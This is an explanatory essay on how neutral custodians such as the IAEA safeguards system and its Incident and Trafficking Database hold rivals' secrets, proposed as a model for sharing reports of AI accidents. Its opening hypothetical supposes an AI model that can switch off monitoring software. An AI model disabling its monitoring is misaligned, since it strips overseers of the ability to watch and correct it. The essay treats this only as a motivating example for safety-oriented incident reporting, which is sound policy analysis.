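# Neutral intermediaries as confidential custodians of sensitive information between rivals

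## What does a neutral custodian of secrets do, and why would rivals use one?

A neutral custodian of secrets is a third party that holds sensitive information from one side of a rivalry and passes on only part of it. Rival states and companies use custodians when they face some of the same dangers. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) holds information that states give it about their nuclear material and carries out inspections to verify that none of the material goes into weapons. Delegates of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) visit prisoners and report in confidence to the authority that holds them. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University receives reports of software flaws and warns the software's makers before it warns the public. A newer question is whether a similar body could hold reports of artificial intelligence (AI) accidents,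 where the rivals are companies and the governments behind them.

Suppose an AI company discovers that its newest model can switch off a piece of monitoring software that a rival also uses. This puts the rival in danger, along with anyone an accident at its laboratory might hurt, including the first company. A warning would be quick to write, but one detailed enough to act on would also reveal that the company has a model this capable, that its own monitoring failed, and perhaps how it tests its models. Governments have long faced a similar problem when they learn something crucial from an informant or an intercepted telephone call, because a rival who reads the warning can work out the source. So the side that knows about the danger keeps quiet, and the danger remains.

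### The four steps

The originator is the side that gives the information. The custodian receives the originator's report, checks it, filters it and passes on what is left.

In *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson list what an international organisation needs before it can store secrets safely: grades of sensitivity for documents, rules on who may read each grade, locks and encryption, and penalties for staff who talk. The number of people who see the secrets varies widely. A draft of the book's theory chapter describes intelligence officers who brief a handful of senior officials in person and leave a few papers to be kept in a safe. It also describes trade disputes in which economists, lawyers and panel members all have to read a company's confidential figures.

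A custodian is more useful than a service that only passes information along because it checks the reports it receives. The recipient never sees the raw report, so it has to rely on someone who has. The custodian's experts compare the report with other submissions and with whatever else they know, or its inspectors, if it has any, check on site.

The custodian next applies a need-to-know filter, deciding which part of the report each recipient gets. In the example, the makers of the monitoring software need the technical details of the flaw. The rival needs to know that it should stop relying on the software until the flaw is fixed. Neither needs the name of the company that found the flaw or a description of that company's model.

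The custodian then shares the filtered version only as far as the originator has agreed, a rule called originator consent. Sometimes the shared version contains none of the original material. For example, if inspectors follow up a tip about a hidden building and find it themselves, the custodian can publish what they saw and keep the tip secret.

A custodian differs from other go-betweens, though they are easily confused. A hotline connects two governments and passes on everything each side sends, unfiltered. A mediator wants a settlement, whereas a custodian can do its job between parties who agree on nothing and never meet. A public regulator can punish, so a company that reports its own accident to one may be handing over evidence against itself. These roles can overlap in practice, as in war crimes tribunals, which keep secrets for states and also send people to prison.

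### When reporting pays

In an example with invented numbers, sharing the warning is worth 10 to the originator because it prevents the accident, but exposure of everything in the report would harm the originator by 25. Silence is worth 0. Telling the rival directly brings both the benefit and the full harm, 10 − 25 = −15, so the originator says nothing.

Now add a custodian. The filtered version keeps 80% of the benefit, since the rival can act on most of the warning without the details, and the custodian leaks the full report with probability 0.1. Reporting is then worth

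0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 25 = 8 − 2.5 = 5.5,

which beats silence. If *B* is the benefit of sharing, *k* the fraction of it that survives the filter, *C* the cost of exposure and *p* the probability of a leak, reporting pays as long as *p* is below *kB/C*. Here that limit is 8/25, or 0.32. Once the leak probability passes 0.32, the originator does better to keep quiet.

At a leak probability of 0.1, the filter could remove almost three quarters of the benefit and reporting would still be worthwhile, so there is room for a cautious filter. But a custodian that is adequate for ordinary secrets may be unsuitable for the most damaging ones, because the acceptable leak probability falls as the harm from exposure rises. If that harm were 100 instead of 25, the originator would need a custodian that leaks less than 8% of the time, which rules out the one in the example.

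Carnegie and Carson also argue that a custodian only has to reduce the harm of disclosure, not eliminate it. One official told them that member states expect a few governments known for cyber-espionage to get into some of his organisation's systems. The members use the systems anyway because the protection still keeps out nearly everyone else. This is reassuring for an organisation with 150 members but much less so for two rivals, because the most likely intruder is then the party from whom the originator is hiding the information.

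The leak probability also has to cover the whole time the report is in the archive. A 5% chance of a breach each year adds up to about 40% over ten years, well above the limit of 0.32. Secrets become less sensitive over time, so a late leak does less harm, but the cumulative risk is still a fair reason to destroy reports that have served their purpose.

The model assumes that reports are true, but a rival might send a false one to make the other side shut down something that works. It also ignores delay. If the custodian takes three weeks to check a warning and the accident happens in the second week, the filtered version provides none of the benefit. Finally, the model assumes that the custodian is neutral. A biased custodian could soften warnings that embarrass a side it favors, or show one side more than the originator agreed to, and the originator might never find out.

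### The case that secrecy draws information out

*The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) argues that this problem occurs in practice, and their book extends the argument from nuclear weapons to war crimes, trade and foreign investment. A state or firm faces a disclosure dilemma when it would gain from revealing something but would also be harmed by how others change their behaviour in response. Carnegie and Carson call this harm "adaptation costs". They recount that Germany incurred such costs during the wars in the former Yugoslavia, when it released drone photographs of killing sites. The release alerted the Serbian leadership, which could then have the mass graves destroyed and the evidence scattered.

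Scholars have usually praised international organisations for spreading information. Carnegie and Carson compare this role to a conveyor belt and point out that it makes adaptation costs worse. For sensitive material, a state needs something closer to a bank vault, run by people who can examine the contents and then announce a conclusion.

States have simpler alternatives to a neutral custodian, but Carnegie and Carson explain why these tend to fail. A state could remove the sensitive details itself and publish the rest. What remains is often too thin to act on, and it is also hard to believe, because the state has a stake in the outcome and has removed the evidence. The state could instead share its secrets only with governments it trusts, but these are rarely the ones it needs to persuade. On the IAEA's board, for example, the United States might show raw intelligence to Britain and Australia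 and still need the votes of Ghana and Estonia. An international body that gathered the secrets itself would solve both problems, but few governments would accept one, since it might one day use its powers against them.

The evidence comes from comparing what states shared before and after an organisation changed its rules. The United States helped to set up and pay for the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, but at first withheld intelligence that tied senior leaders to the atrocities. After the tribunal adopted procedures to protect such material, including more closed hearings, the United States shared intelligence that helped prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević, the Yugoslav president. Carnegie and Carson (2020), in *Nuclear Proliferation*, find that states gave the IAEA more intelligence after it strengthened its protection of such material, and that the number of suspected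 nuclear facilities fell. Carnegie and Carson (2020), in *International Trade*, report that governments gave the World Trade Organization more business secrets after it introduced safeguards for them, and that trade cooperation grew in the industries concerned.

These comparisons have limits, because the reforms were not random and secret disclosures are hard to count. Carnegie and Carson say that the end of the Cold War made room for change at the IAEA and for the war crimes tribunals, and the same improvement in relations could have led to more disclosure without any new safes or rules. The trade result is harder to explain this way, because a general improvement in relations would not single out the industries in which confidential data matter most. Still, the practice is common enough to suggest that states find it useful. By Carnegie and Carson's count, almost half of international organisations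 have some process for keeping sensitive information confidential. A review of their book in Ethics & International Affairs' *Briefly Noted* (2021) puts the number of organisations in the data at 106.

Even when a custodian keeps their secrets, states choose what to share with it, and outsiders cannot see what they hold back. Carnegie and Carson (2020), in *War Crimes*, find that confidentiality led the United States to share intelligence when it had a political interest in the prosecution. According to Ethics & International Affairs, the United States supplies the IAEA with more intelligence than any other state, and the agency has come to scrutinize countries such as Iran more closely than American allies such as Pakistan. Even a custodian that judges every report fairly can end up with a lopsided picture. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, considers intelligence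 sharing critical to verifying arms control agreements but sees risks for both the verification body and the agencies that supply it.

States also keep quiet for reasons that confidential storage doesn't address. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicising violations can weaken a rule by showing everyone how often others break it. A government that fears this effect may not want the custodian to announce a conclusion at all, even if the source stays hidden.

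The most serious gap in applying the theory to accidents is that it mainly concerns information about others. Carnegie and Carson consider the political gain from proving that a rival broke the rules or from clearing one's own name. On their account, a state whose secret incriminates itself or an ally faces no dilemma and stays silent. A company reporting its own failed monitoring is in a similar position. It might still report the failure to help prevent a shared disaster, a benefit their theory does not consider, but it would have to weigh that benefit against blame as well as adaptation costs. A custodian for such reports would therefore have to hide who made the report as well as how they knew.

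### Why a go-between can achieve what direct talk cannot

Game theorists have studied whether anyone will admit a weakness to a go-between. They use "mediator" to mean any impartial device that takes in private messages and sends out messages or recommendations by a known rule, a more abstract idea than a diplomat who seeks a settlement. A custodian with a published filter fits this definition.

The simplest illustration involves a pigeon. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) traces it to the economist Roger Myerson, and the blog post *An Example Where Imperfect Message Transmission Helps* (2007) gives the payoffs. A sender knows whether the world is in state A or state B, which are equally likely. A receiver, who does not know, must choose X, Y or Z. The sender's payoff comes first in each cell.

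| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 2, 3 | 0, 2 | −1, 0 |
| State B | 1, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |

If messages always arrive, the sender won't always report the state honestly. If the receiver believed the messages, it would choose X on hearing "A" and Z on hearing "B". In state B the sender gets 1 from X and 0 from Z, so it would say "A". The receiver expects this, so it ignores the message and chooses the safe option, Y, which gives the sender 1 on average and the receiver 2.

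Now suppose the message travels by a pigeon that arrives only half the time, and the sender releases it only in state A. If the pigeon arrives, the receiver knows that the state is A and chooses X. If it does not, the receiver cannot tell whether it was lost or never sent. State B is then twice as likely as A, and no choice is better than Y. The sender has no reason to lie in state B, because sending nothing leads the receiver to choose Y, which gives the sender a payoff of 2, while releasing the pigeon would give it 1.5 on average. The sender's average payoff rises from 1 to 1.5 and the receiver's from 2 to 2.25. Both gain because the receiver learns less than a perfect channel could carry. A mediator can blur messages on purpose, and with more control than a pigeon allows. As Blume and colleagues note, Myerson and Françoise Forges showed that such devices can make possible outcomes that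 the players could not otherwise reach.

Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, tested a confidential mediator in a game about conflict. Two players divide 100 points, and each is secretly strong or weak. If they fight, the prize shrinks to 70. A strong player takes all of it from a weak one, and players of equal strength split it. Each player makes a confidential claim about their strength to a computer, which proposes a division by a rule that everyone knows. When one player claims to be strong and the other weak, it usually proposes 70 to 30 but sometimes an even split. When both claim to be strong, it proposes an even split half the time and otherwise makes no proposal, so the players fight. A strong player who is offered 50 therefore cannot tell whether the opponent is strong or weak. If everyone has been honest, fighting would also earn that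 player 50 on average, so accepting the offer loses nothing on average. In theory, this yields peace 87.5% of the time when half the players are strong.

Confidentiality made people more candid. In that version of the game, weak players admitted their weakness 31% of the time when they wrote to each other and 57% of the time when they wrote to the computer. Yet peace was no more frequent. The scheme works only if players are almost perfectly honest. Once some weak players pose as strong, an even split becomes a sign that the opponent may well be weak, so a strong player does better to refuse it and fight. Casella and colleagues also note that there are many ways of playing the game in which each person loses little but the result is still conflict. The increase in candor is encouraging for a custodian, which needs originators to admit weakness. The failure to increase peace is a warning,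 because a custodian's recipient sees only the filtered version and has to decide whether to act on it.

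## How does the IAEA protect what inspected states reveal to it?

Reporting to the IAEA is compulsory, unlike a company's voluntary report of its own accident to a custodian. A state without nuclear weapons that joins the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) must sign a safeguards agreement, declare its nuclear material to the IAEA and let inspectors check the declaration. In return, the IAEA promises to keep what it learns confidential, with the large exception that it can report the state to the United Nations Security Council.

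### From the plant to the Agency's files

Enriched uranium can fuel power stations or, with further enrichment, be used in bombs. A state that builds an enrichment plant describes it to the Agency in a design information questionnaire. The contents follow INFCIRC/153, a 1972 model agreement that appears in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). They include the plant's purpose, capacity, location and layout, the route nuclear material takes through it, and how its operators measure the material. Much of this would be useful to a competitor or to someone planning to bomb the plant.

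Under the model agreement, the Agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs and may use the design information only for listed purposes, mainly to decide where to measure. Inspectors divide the plant into areas for which they can measure everything that goes in and out, and choose the points where they will take readings or install cameras and seals. On routine inspections, they have access only to those points and the plant's records. They also check the building against the declared design, which they may do throughout the life of the plant, including its decommissioning, according to the IAEA's overview of safeguards.

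A state can ask the IAEA to draw a boundary around a process that involves commercial secrets and account for the uranium going in and out. In a hypothetical example, 100 kg of uranium enters a closed section of the plant, 97 kg leaves as product and 2.8 kg leaves as waste. The remaining 0.2 kg is "material unaccounted for", and the inspectors work out whether measurement error could explain it. They can do this without seeing the machines inside.

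Some secrets never reach the Agency. The NPT bans nuclear explosives but not every military use of nuclear material, so a state may withdraw uranium from safeguards to fuel a submarine. The Agency must agree to the arrangements and know the total quantity, but the agreement must not involve classified knowledge of the military activity.

Once the questionnaire reaches the Agency's headquarters in Vienna, several rules protect it. Article VII of the Statute, the Agency's founding treaty, forbids the Director General and staff to disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information learned through their work. Paragraph 5 of the model agreement binds the Agency as a whole, forbidding it to pass information from safeguards to any state, organization or person, with two exceptions. Staff may have what they need for their safeguards duties, and the Board of Governors may receive specific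 information, but only as far as the Agency's responsibilities require. The Board may publish summaries of a state's nuclear material if the state agrees.

Article 15 of the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that gives inspectors wider access, also requires the IAEA to maintain a "stringent regime" against disclosure. The regime must cover the handling of documents, terms of employment and procedures for suspected breaches, and the Board must approve and periodically review it. By the end of 2025, 144 states had an Additional Protocol in force.

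Iran's ambassador described the IAEA's internal confidentiality rules in a letter of complaint, which the Agency circulated at Iran's request as *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021). A state may ask the Agency to classify a document as "safeguards confidential", and the Agency may then declassify it only with that state's consent, which is the strictest form of originator consent. Staff remain bound to secrecy after they leave, and on departure they must affirm that they are taking no confidential safeguards material with them.

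The letter also gives history that fits Carnegie and Carson's argument that states disclose more when their information is protected. The committee that drafted the Additional Protocol assumed that the Board would adopt a confidentiality regime before the protocol or together with it. The Board endorsed the regime in March 1997, and the Agency published the model protocol that September. States were about to give inspectors much wider access and wanted the confidentiality rules settled first.

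### Letting inspectors look without handing over a copy

Paragraph 8 of the model agreement lets a state that doesn't trust the Agency's files in Vienna keep its most sensitive drawings at home. If the state asks, the Agency must examine them on the state's premises. The state need not send a copy, provided that the original stays available for further examination.

The United States has turned this option into a procedure for companies through a Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulation, *Communication of information to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)* (10 CFR 75.13). A company identifies the document, or the part of it, that it wants to hold back and gives its reasons. The commission weighs the company's competitive position against the country's promise to cooperate with the Agency. If it grants the request, it chooses a place where inspectors can read the document. Where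 the safeguards agreements allow, it can also withhold certain information from inspectors entirely. A company has to ask separately to keep a document from the public and to keep it from the Agency.

Leaving the drawing with the inspected state avoids the risk of theft that would build up over years if a copy were archived in Vienna. It also makes the inspectors' work harder, because analysts at headquarters cannot compare the drawing with other evidence whenever a question comes up, and they lose access to it if the state stops cooperating. Inspectors can still remember what they read, so the arrangement works best for details that are hard to memorize.

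Managed access applies a similar idea to places. Under Article 7 of the Additional Protocol, a state can ask for special arrangements during a visit to protect commercial secrets, to meet safety or security requirements, or to prevent the spread of knowledge useful for making weapons. It could, for example, cover a machine with a sheet while inspectors wipe the floor beside it for traces of uranium. The state may say in advance where it expects to need such arrangements, but it may not use them to stop the Agency from doing what is necessary to give credible assurance that the site contains no undeclared nuclear material.

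### A custodian that can also accuse

The Director General reports inspection results to the Board, which has 35 member states. For a plant without problems, the Board needs to know little about the design. If the Board finds that the Agency cannot verify that no material has gone to weapons, paragraph 19 of the model agreement allows it to report the state to the Security Council, but it must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure the Board. The Board doesn't have to show that any material is missing, so it can report a state that withholds too much information for the Agency to verify this.

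*Legal Framework for IAEA Safeguards* (Rockwood, 2013) lists the other measures in Article XII.C of the Statute. The Agency can call on the state to put matters right, report it to all member states and the UN General Assembly, ask for the return of equipment and material, and suspend the state's membership rights.

The IAEA promises inspected states less than full secrecy. Its position resembles that of a company's auditor, who keeps the ledgers private but publishes an opinion that can ruin the company. The inspected state consents to this at the start, usually by signing the agreement, and cannot later veto an unfavourable conclusion.

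The Agency's reassurance is worth having because it can also accuse states of violations. If it had promised to keep violations secret, a state's neighbours would learn nothing from the Agency's silence. But confidentiality does not persuade a guilty state to incriminate itself, so the system has to rely on inspections and the threat of a referral to deal with such states.

### How confidential reports on Iran become public

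Iran has complained about leaks for two decades. In September 2005, Iran told the Agency that Western media always obtained the Director General's restricted reports before the Board met, and asked it to bear in mind the threat of armed attack on Iran's nuclear plants.

The leaks are easy to document because journalists openly say they have seen the reports. The Associated Press quoted a confidential report of February 2026 in a story carried by Newsday, and a later one, circulated to member states in June, in a story carried by Ynetnews. It is less clear who leaks them. In its 2021 letter to the IAEA, Iran pointed to GovAtom, a website through which the Agency distributes reports to all its member states, not only those on the Board. Iran said the site had more than 1,000 users, including some who had left their countries' missions but still had active accounts. If each of 1,000 readers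 had an independent 0.1% chance of leaking a given report, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63%. The staff rules don't apply to the diplomats who read the reports, so they can't prevent these leaks.

In 2021 Iran complained about detailed reports and briefings, their early release, and former officials whom it accused of breaking confidentiality. It gave no example of a plant's drawings leaking, which would reveal much more than a leaked report. The evidence therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Iran's, that a state should expect whatever the Director General tells the Board to become public. There is little evidence here about how secure the files behind the reports are.

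The Board itself also publishes reports. In a resolution of 12 June 2025, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), it decided to release the Director General's reports on the disputed issues. Later that year it released his September and November reports on Iran, each eight days after its date. The November report, also titled *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), estimates Iran's enriched uranium to a tenth of a kilogram and names the plants that the Agency believes the June 2025 attacks damaged.

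Iran had objected to this practice in 2021. It argued that the Agency may publish only summaries, and only with Iran's consent. It also argued that Iran's detailed arrangements with the Agency allow these summaries to include only a list of facilities and totals in "effective kilograms". For uranium enriched to 1% or more, effective kilograms are the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% comes to at most 440.9 × 0.6², or about 159 effective kilograms. About 63,500 kg of uranium enriched to 5%, which is far less useful for weapons, would give the same total.

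The wording of paragraph 5 gives Iran a reasonable case against publication, since the only sentence about publishing requires the state's consent. Iran's case for giving the Board less detail is weaker, because a total in effective kilograms would conceal how much of the uranium is close to weapons grade, which is what worries the Board.

### The Fordow pages and the attacks of June 2025

One well-documented lapse involved design information. At the end of an inspection on 14 May 2025 at Fordow, one of Iran's enrichment plants, Agency inspectors kept some pages of the design questionnaire and took them to Vienna instead of returning them to the Agency's workroom at the plant. The pages described parts of the interior, but nothing in them compromised the plant's security. The Agency returned them on 26 May and told Iran that it regretted the oversight. The Agency gives this account in the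 Director General's September report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear facilities on 13 June, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The attacks damaged Fordow, among other plants. In August Iran called the two inspectors' conduct a breach of the safeguards agreement and withdrew its acceptance of them. The Agency replied that this was unjustified because no breach of confidentiality had occurred.

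Both sides agree that the pages left the plant, but they disagree about whether this broke the agreement. Taking papers to the Agency's own headquarters is different from showing them to an outsider, and nothing in the Agency's account suggests that an outsider saw them. But the Agency was judging its own conduct, so its denial is less persuasive than a ruling from a commission on confidentiality disputes would have been. Iran had proposed such a commission in 2021, modelled on one at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects chemical plants.

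Iran has also linked the Agency more directly to its enemies. In a note of 3 June 2025, which the IAEA published as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), it accused the Agency of basing its main findings on documents from Israel. Iran said that Israel carries out sabotage and attacks in Iran and assassinates Iranian nuclear scientists. The complaint is about intelligence that member states give the Agency, so even if it is correct, it doesn't show that the Agency passed information to them.

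After the attacks, Iran's complaint was about the Agency's role as accuser. In a resolution on 12 June, the Board had found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement for not cooperating over undeclared nuclear material and activities. The attacks began the next day. According to Press TV (2025), Iran's state broadcaster, the attackers used the resolution to try to justify the war. The timing doesn't show that the resolution caused the attacks, which must have taken far more than a day to plan.

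The most damaging allegation against the Agency, still unproven, is that its confidential information helped the attackers find plants or scientists to target. The Fordow pages and the leaked reports show that the Agency's system can fail, but they don't show that its files reached Israel or the United States. The allegation is also hard to refute, because attackers don't reveal which of many possible sources they used, such as spies or satellites. After the attacks, the Agency publicly called on all parties to show restraint. Its Director General, Rafael Grossi, told the Board that no one should attack nuclear facilities under any circumstances.

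### Iran suspends cooperation

The Agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began and by the end of June had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for safety reasons. On 2 July 2025 Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation until its Supreme National Security Council decided that certain conditions had been met. Grossi replied that nothing could suspend the safeguards agreement, but offered to adapt inspection methods to Iran's security concerns.

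On 9 September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume. Iran was to report on the damaged plants and the material in them, and the Agency would continue to give advance notice of inspections elsewhere. Eghtesad Online's *Iran Warns IAEA Deal Will Be Voided If Hostile Actions Recur* (2025) reported a warning from the Supreme National Security Council that renewed hostile acts would end the arrangement. By November, inspectors had visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant and several undamaged sites in Tehran but none of the damaged plants, and the Agency had lost track of the enriched uranium.

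A state that fears an attack may tell the IAEA very little about a nuclear site. On 12 June 2025, Iran notified the IAEA of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors were due to visit when the attacks began. In November, the IAEA reported that it still did not know exactly where the plant was, whether it held nuclear material or whether the attacks had damaged it.

The enriched uranium presents the same problem. Inspectors need to know where it is to verify it, and so does anyone who wants to bomb it. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a report was worth 8 to the originator if nothing leaked. If a leak would do 1,000 in harm, reporting benefits the originator only when the chance of a leak is below 0.8%. The Agency could reduce the risk by giving the Board quantities without locations. But more people now receive its reports. Since a Board resolution of November 2025, the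 Director General has also sent his reports on Iran to the Security Council, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

Fear of leaks cannot explain the whole dispute. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, more than four years before the attacks, and linked the decision to the American withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear deal. The Agency has also concluded that Iran failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three locations, which Iran denies. A government that wanted to hide a weapons programme would make the same complaints about confidentiality as one that only feared being bombed.

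Relations worsened in 2026. In a letter of 2 February, Iran told the Agency that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" because of threats and acts of aggression. A new war began on 28 February and brought further strikes on nuclear facilities. In June, Iran and the United States signed a memorandum on ending the war, and Grossi said that inspections would go ahead (Reuters, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026). Tehran insisted that key sites would stay closed until a final deal (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*). In September, Iran again rejected routine inspections (Press TV, *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression*, 2026). At a Security Council meeting in October, Grossi urged Iran to grant immediate access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*,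 2026).

By 19 November 2026, inspectors had not returned to the plants bombed in June 2025. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that they had visited only Bushehr in the previous quarter and that Iran had not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of stonewalling. *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (Press TV, 2026) reports that Iran's ambassador accused the four countries of blaming the victim. Iran also cited an American offer of a reward for nuclear information, according to *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (EconoTimes, 2026). Such an offer gives anyone with access to Iran's secrets, in Tehran or Vienna, a financial reason to pass them on.

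## How does the IAEA's trafficking database pass on incident reports?

The IAEA also runs a voluntary reporting system, the Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB). It collects governments' reports of stolen, lost, smuggled or dumped nuclear and other radioactive material and passes them on to other governments. It is the closest working model for sharing AI incidents through a custodian, because governments are often reporting failures in their own countries and some of the governments receiving the reports are their rivals. According to an IAEA fact sheet (2017), the members at the end of 2016 included Iran and Israel, India and Pakistan, and the United States, Russia and China.

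Governments turned to the IAEA for help after the first documented cases of nuclear smuggling in the 1990s. Its Board asked for a database in March 1995, and in August the agency invited states to start reporting. Under the IAEA's *Guidelines for the ITDB States' Points of Contact* (2023), any state can join, even one outside the IAEA, by naming a point of contact to send and receive reports. Members are not required to report incidents. States that don't join may still send reports, but they don't receive any.

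### The path of a stolen camera

In a hypothetical case, thieves steal a van from a motorway car park. The van contains a radiography camera, which uses radioactive iridium-192 to check welds for cracks. The owner tells the police and the national nuclear regulator, and one of them tells the point of contact. The point of contact agrees with both on what information may leave the country, then fills in an online form.

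Part 1 of the form holds the basic facts, such as the date and place, the material, and whether anyone has recovered it. Part 2 holds the narrative, where the point of contact might write in this case that the thieves jammed the van's tracking signal and that the police suspect a gang that usually steals tools. The point of contact should leave out personal details of anyone involved.

Part 1 also places the incident in one of three groups. Group I is for incidents with a confirmed or likely link to trafficking or malicious use, Group II for those where the intent is unclear, and Group III for those with no likely link. A theft can fall into any of them, depending on what the reporting state says about the intent. The camera starts in Group II because nobody knows what the thieves wanted. If the police later establish that the thieves wanted the van, the state updates its report and the incident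 moves to Group III. Of the 4,626 incidents states had reported by the end of 2025, 359 were in Group I, 1,120 in Group II and 3,147 in Group III, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International.

The secretariat, the IAEA staff who run the database, notifies every point of contact that a new report has arrived. Fixed rules determine how much each recipient can read.

| Recipient | What it receives |
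|---|---|
| Participating states | Part 1, and Part 2 unless the reporting state restricts it; quarterly bulletins and a two-yearly analysis |
| The IAEA's safeguards department and its emergency centre | Part 1, and Part 2 unless the reporting state restricts it |
| International organisations such as INTERPOL | Part 1 and the quarterly bulletins |
| The public | Yearly totals |

Up to five people in each of the 145 member states can have access to the restricted website, for a total of as many as 725 readers. They can pass reports on to colleagues who need them. Canada, for example, sends reports in Groups I and II to a list of mostly police, intelligence and border officers, and reports in all three groups to a smaller list of people who look for lessons in them. Under the guidelines, a state should not publish another state's data without that state's consent. The guidelines are advisory,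 so compliance probably depends on each state's wish to have its own reports treated the same way.

The secretariat hardly uses its own judgement. The need-to-know filter is a set of fixed rules plus a single choice by the originator, who knows in advance which kinds of reader will see what. That makes it easier to trust than a custodian who decides case by case, but a state that restricts Part 2 must hide it from every other member. If the police in the example worry that other gangs will copy the jamming trick, their government can restrict the narrative. Customs officers abroad will still know to look for the camera, but regulators there will not learn that thieves have found a way around the trackers, which may be the most useful thing in the report. The government can still tell a trusted neighbour directly, and the guidelines encourage such contacts.

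The IAEA split its incident report form in two in 1996, a year after the database opened, so that states could restrict some of the data. The reports are still not anonymous, because members can search the database by country. Israel, for example, can see that a report came from Iran. A company reporting its own accident to competitors would probably want more protection.

The secretariat also checks reports less thoroughly than safeguards inspectors check a declaration. It can question the point of contact, but since 2017 software has copied the state's form into the database unchanged. Readers have to rely on the reporting government's honesty, although a government has little to gain from falsely reporting its own camera stolen.

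### When the inspectors read the reports too

The safeguards department ran the database until 2003, when the Agency moved it to a new nuclear security office. The department still receives the reports, and it is the part of the Agency whose findings can lead to a state being referred to the Security Council.

This hardly matters for the stolen camera, because safeguards cover nuclear material such as uranium and plutonium, not iridium. By the IAEA's count, only 14% of incidents since 1993 involved nuclear material. If the thieves had instead taken enriched uranium that the state had declared, the state would already have to account for the loss under its safeguards agreement, and a report to the ITDB would add little. If the state had never declared the uranium, the report would be evidence of a violation. Restricting Part 2 would not help much, since Part 1 gives the material and the place.

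The inspectors' access should therefore discourage candid reporting mainly among states that are hiding nuclear material, which would be unlikely to report its theft anyway. It could also make an honest state hesitate if it has found uranium at a scrapyard and is not yet sure whether its own records of nuclear material are wrong. An AI custodian that shared reports with a regulator would probably discourage more reports, because a regulator's powers may also cover ordinary accidents.

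It is hard to judge from the move in 2003 how much the inspectors' role mattered, because other things changed as well. Reports in Group III rose between 2003 and 2005, when, as the IAEA notes, border posts and scrapyards were installing more radiation detectors. The Agency attributes a jump in 2006 to one country's new reporting practice. The safeguards department can also still read the reports, so the move is a poor test of what would happen if it could not.

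### Why the database is not an alarm system

The ITDB's terms of reference encourage states to report within 24 hours if possible. According to the guidelines, states rarely manage this, and the database is not an alert system. A point of contact may have to wait for a laboratory to identify the material, or for a prosecutor to release details of a criminal case. States can also report minor incidents together every quarter, in a shorter form.

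States sometimes report incidents long after they happen. They reported 236 incidents in 2025, up from 147 in 2024, and the IAEA attributes the increase to retrospective reporting, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). A single year's total is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous that year was.

A late report of the stolen camera would not help stop the van at the border, but it could help officials identify the camera if it turned up in another country, by comparing its markings or photographs with earlier reports. This is realistic because so much stolen material stays missing. States have reported 730 thefts and attempted thefts since 1993, almost 55% of them during authorised transport. In more than 59% of those transport cases, nobody has recovered the material, according to Nuclear Engineering International.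 Late reports can also reveal patterns, such as the rising share of thefts that happen in transport.

The Agency has a separate website for emergencies, the Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies (USIE). The IAEA's *USIE 20 Years of 24/7 Secure Nuclear and Radiological Emergency Communication* reports more than 1,400 registered users from over 150 member states and 19 international organisations. When a government fills in an emergency form, the system alerts the Agency, and users receive an alert when a report is posted. Users can also ask other countries for help through the site. USIE has its own confidentiality rules and limits access to officials whose role requires it, but it is designed to send messages quickly.

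Energy Jobline carried an account of how quickly USIE worked after a strong earthquake hit Japan's Ishikawa Prefecture on 1 January 2024. Just over an hour after the earthquake, the Agency received a USIE message that six nuclear power plants might be affected. When Japan later confirmed that all its plants were operating normally, other countries received the news within seconds of its posting.

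A state can report the same theft through both USIE and the ITDB, so that careful filtering doesn't delay an urgent warning. If the thieves had broken the camera open and left the iridium where people might pick it up, the government could send a warning through USIE at once and file a fuller account with the ITDB when the investigation was further along. The warning would need to include the nature and location of the danger, but details about the jammed tracker could wait.

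### Why most members report nothing

Only 34 of the 145 participating states reported an incident in 2025, and 32 did in 2024, according to the IAEA (2025). In 2016, 34 of 134 did. More states have joined the database since then, but the number that report in a given year has not increased.

Some of the other 111 states presumably had nothing to report in 2025. A small country with a few hospital sources may go years without losing one. But incidents can also go unreported for reasons unrelated to secrecy. A country without detectors at its borders may never notice a contaminated shipment. The police may find stolen material and tell only the courts, so the point of contact never hears of it, which the guidelines specifically warn about. Paperwork matters too, since the Agency created the short form because points of contact found it burdensome to report frequent minor incidents one by one.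 And because members receive other states' reports whether or not they send any, a busy official loses little by putting off the form.

Confidentiality matters only if an incident gets past all these obstacles and the government then decides to keep it quiet. According to the guidelines, some governments may treat such incidents as classified, and police may consider details sensitive during an investigation. A government might also be embarrassed, or fear that describing the theft would help future thieves.

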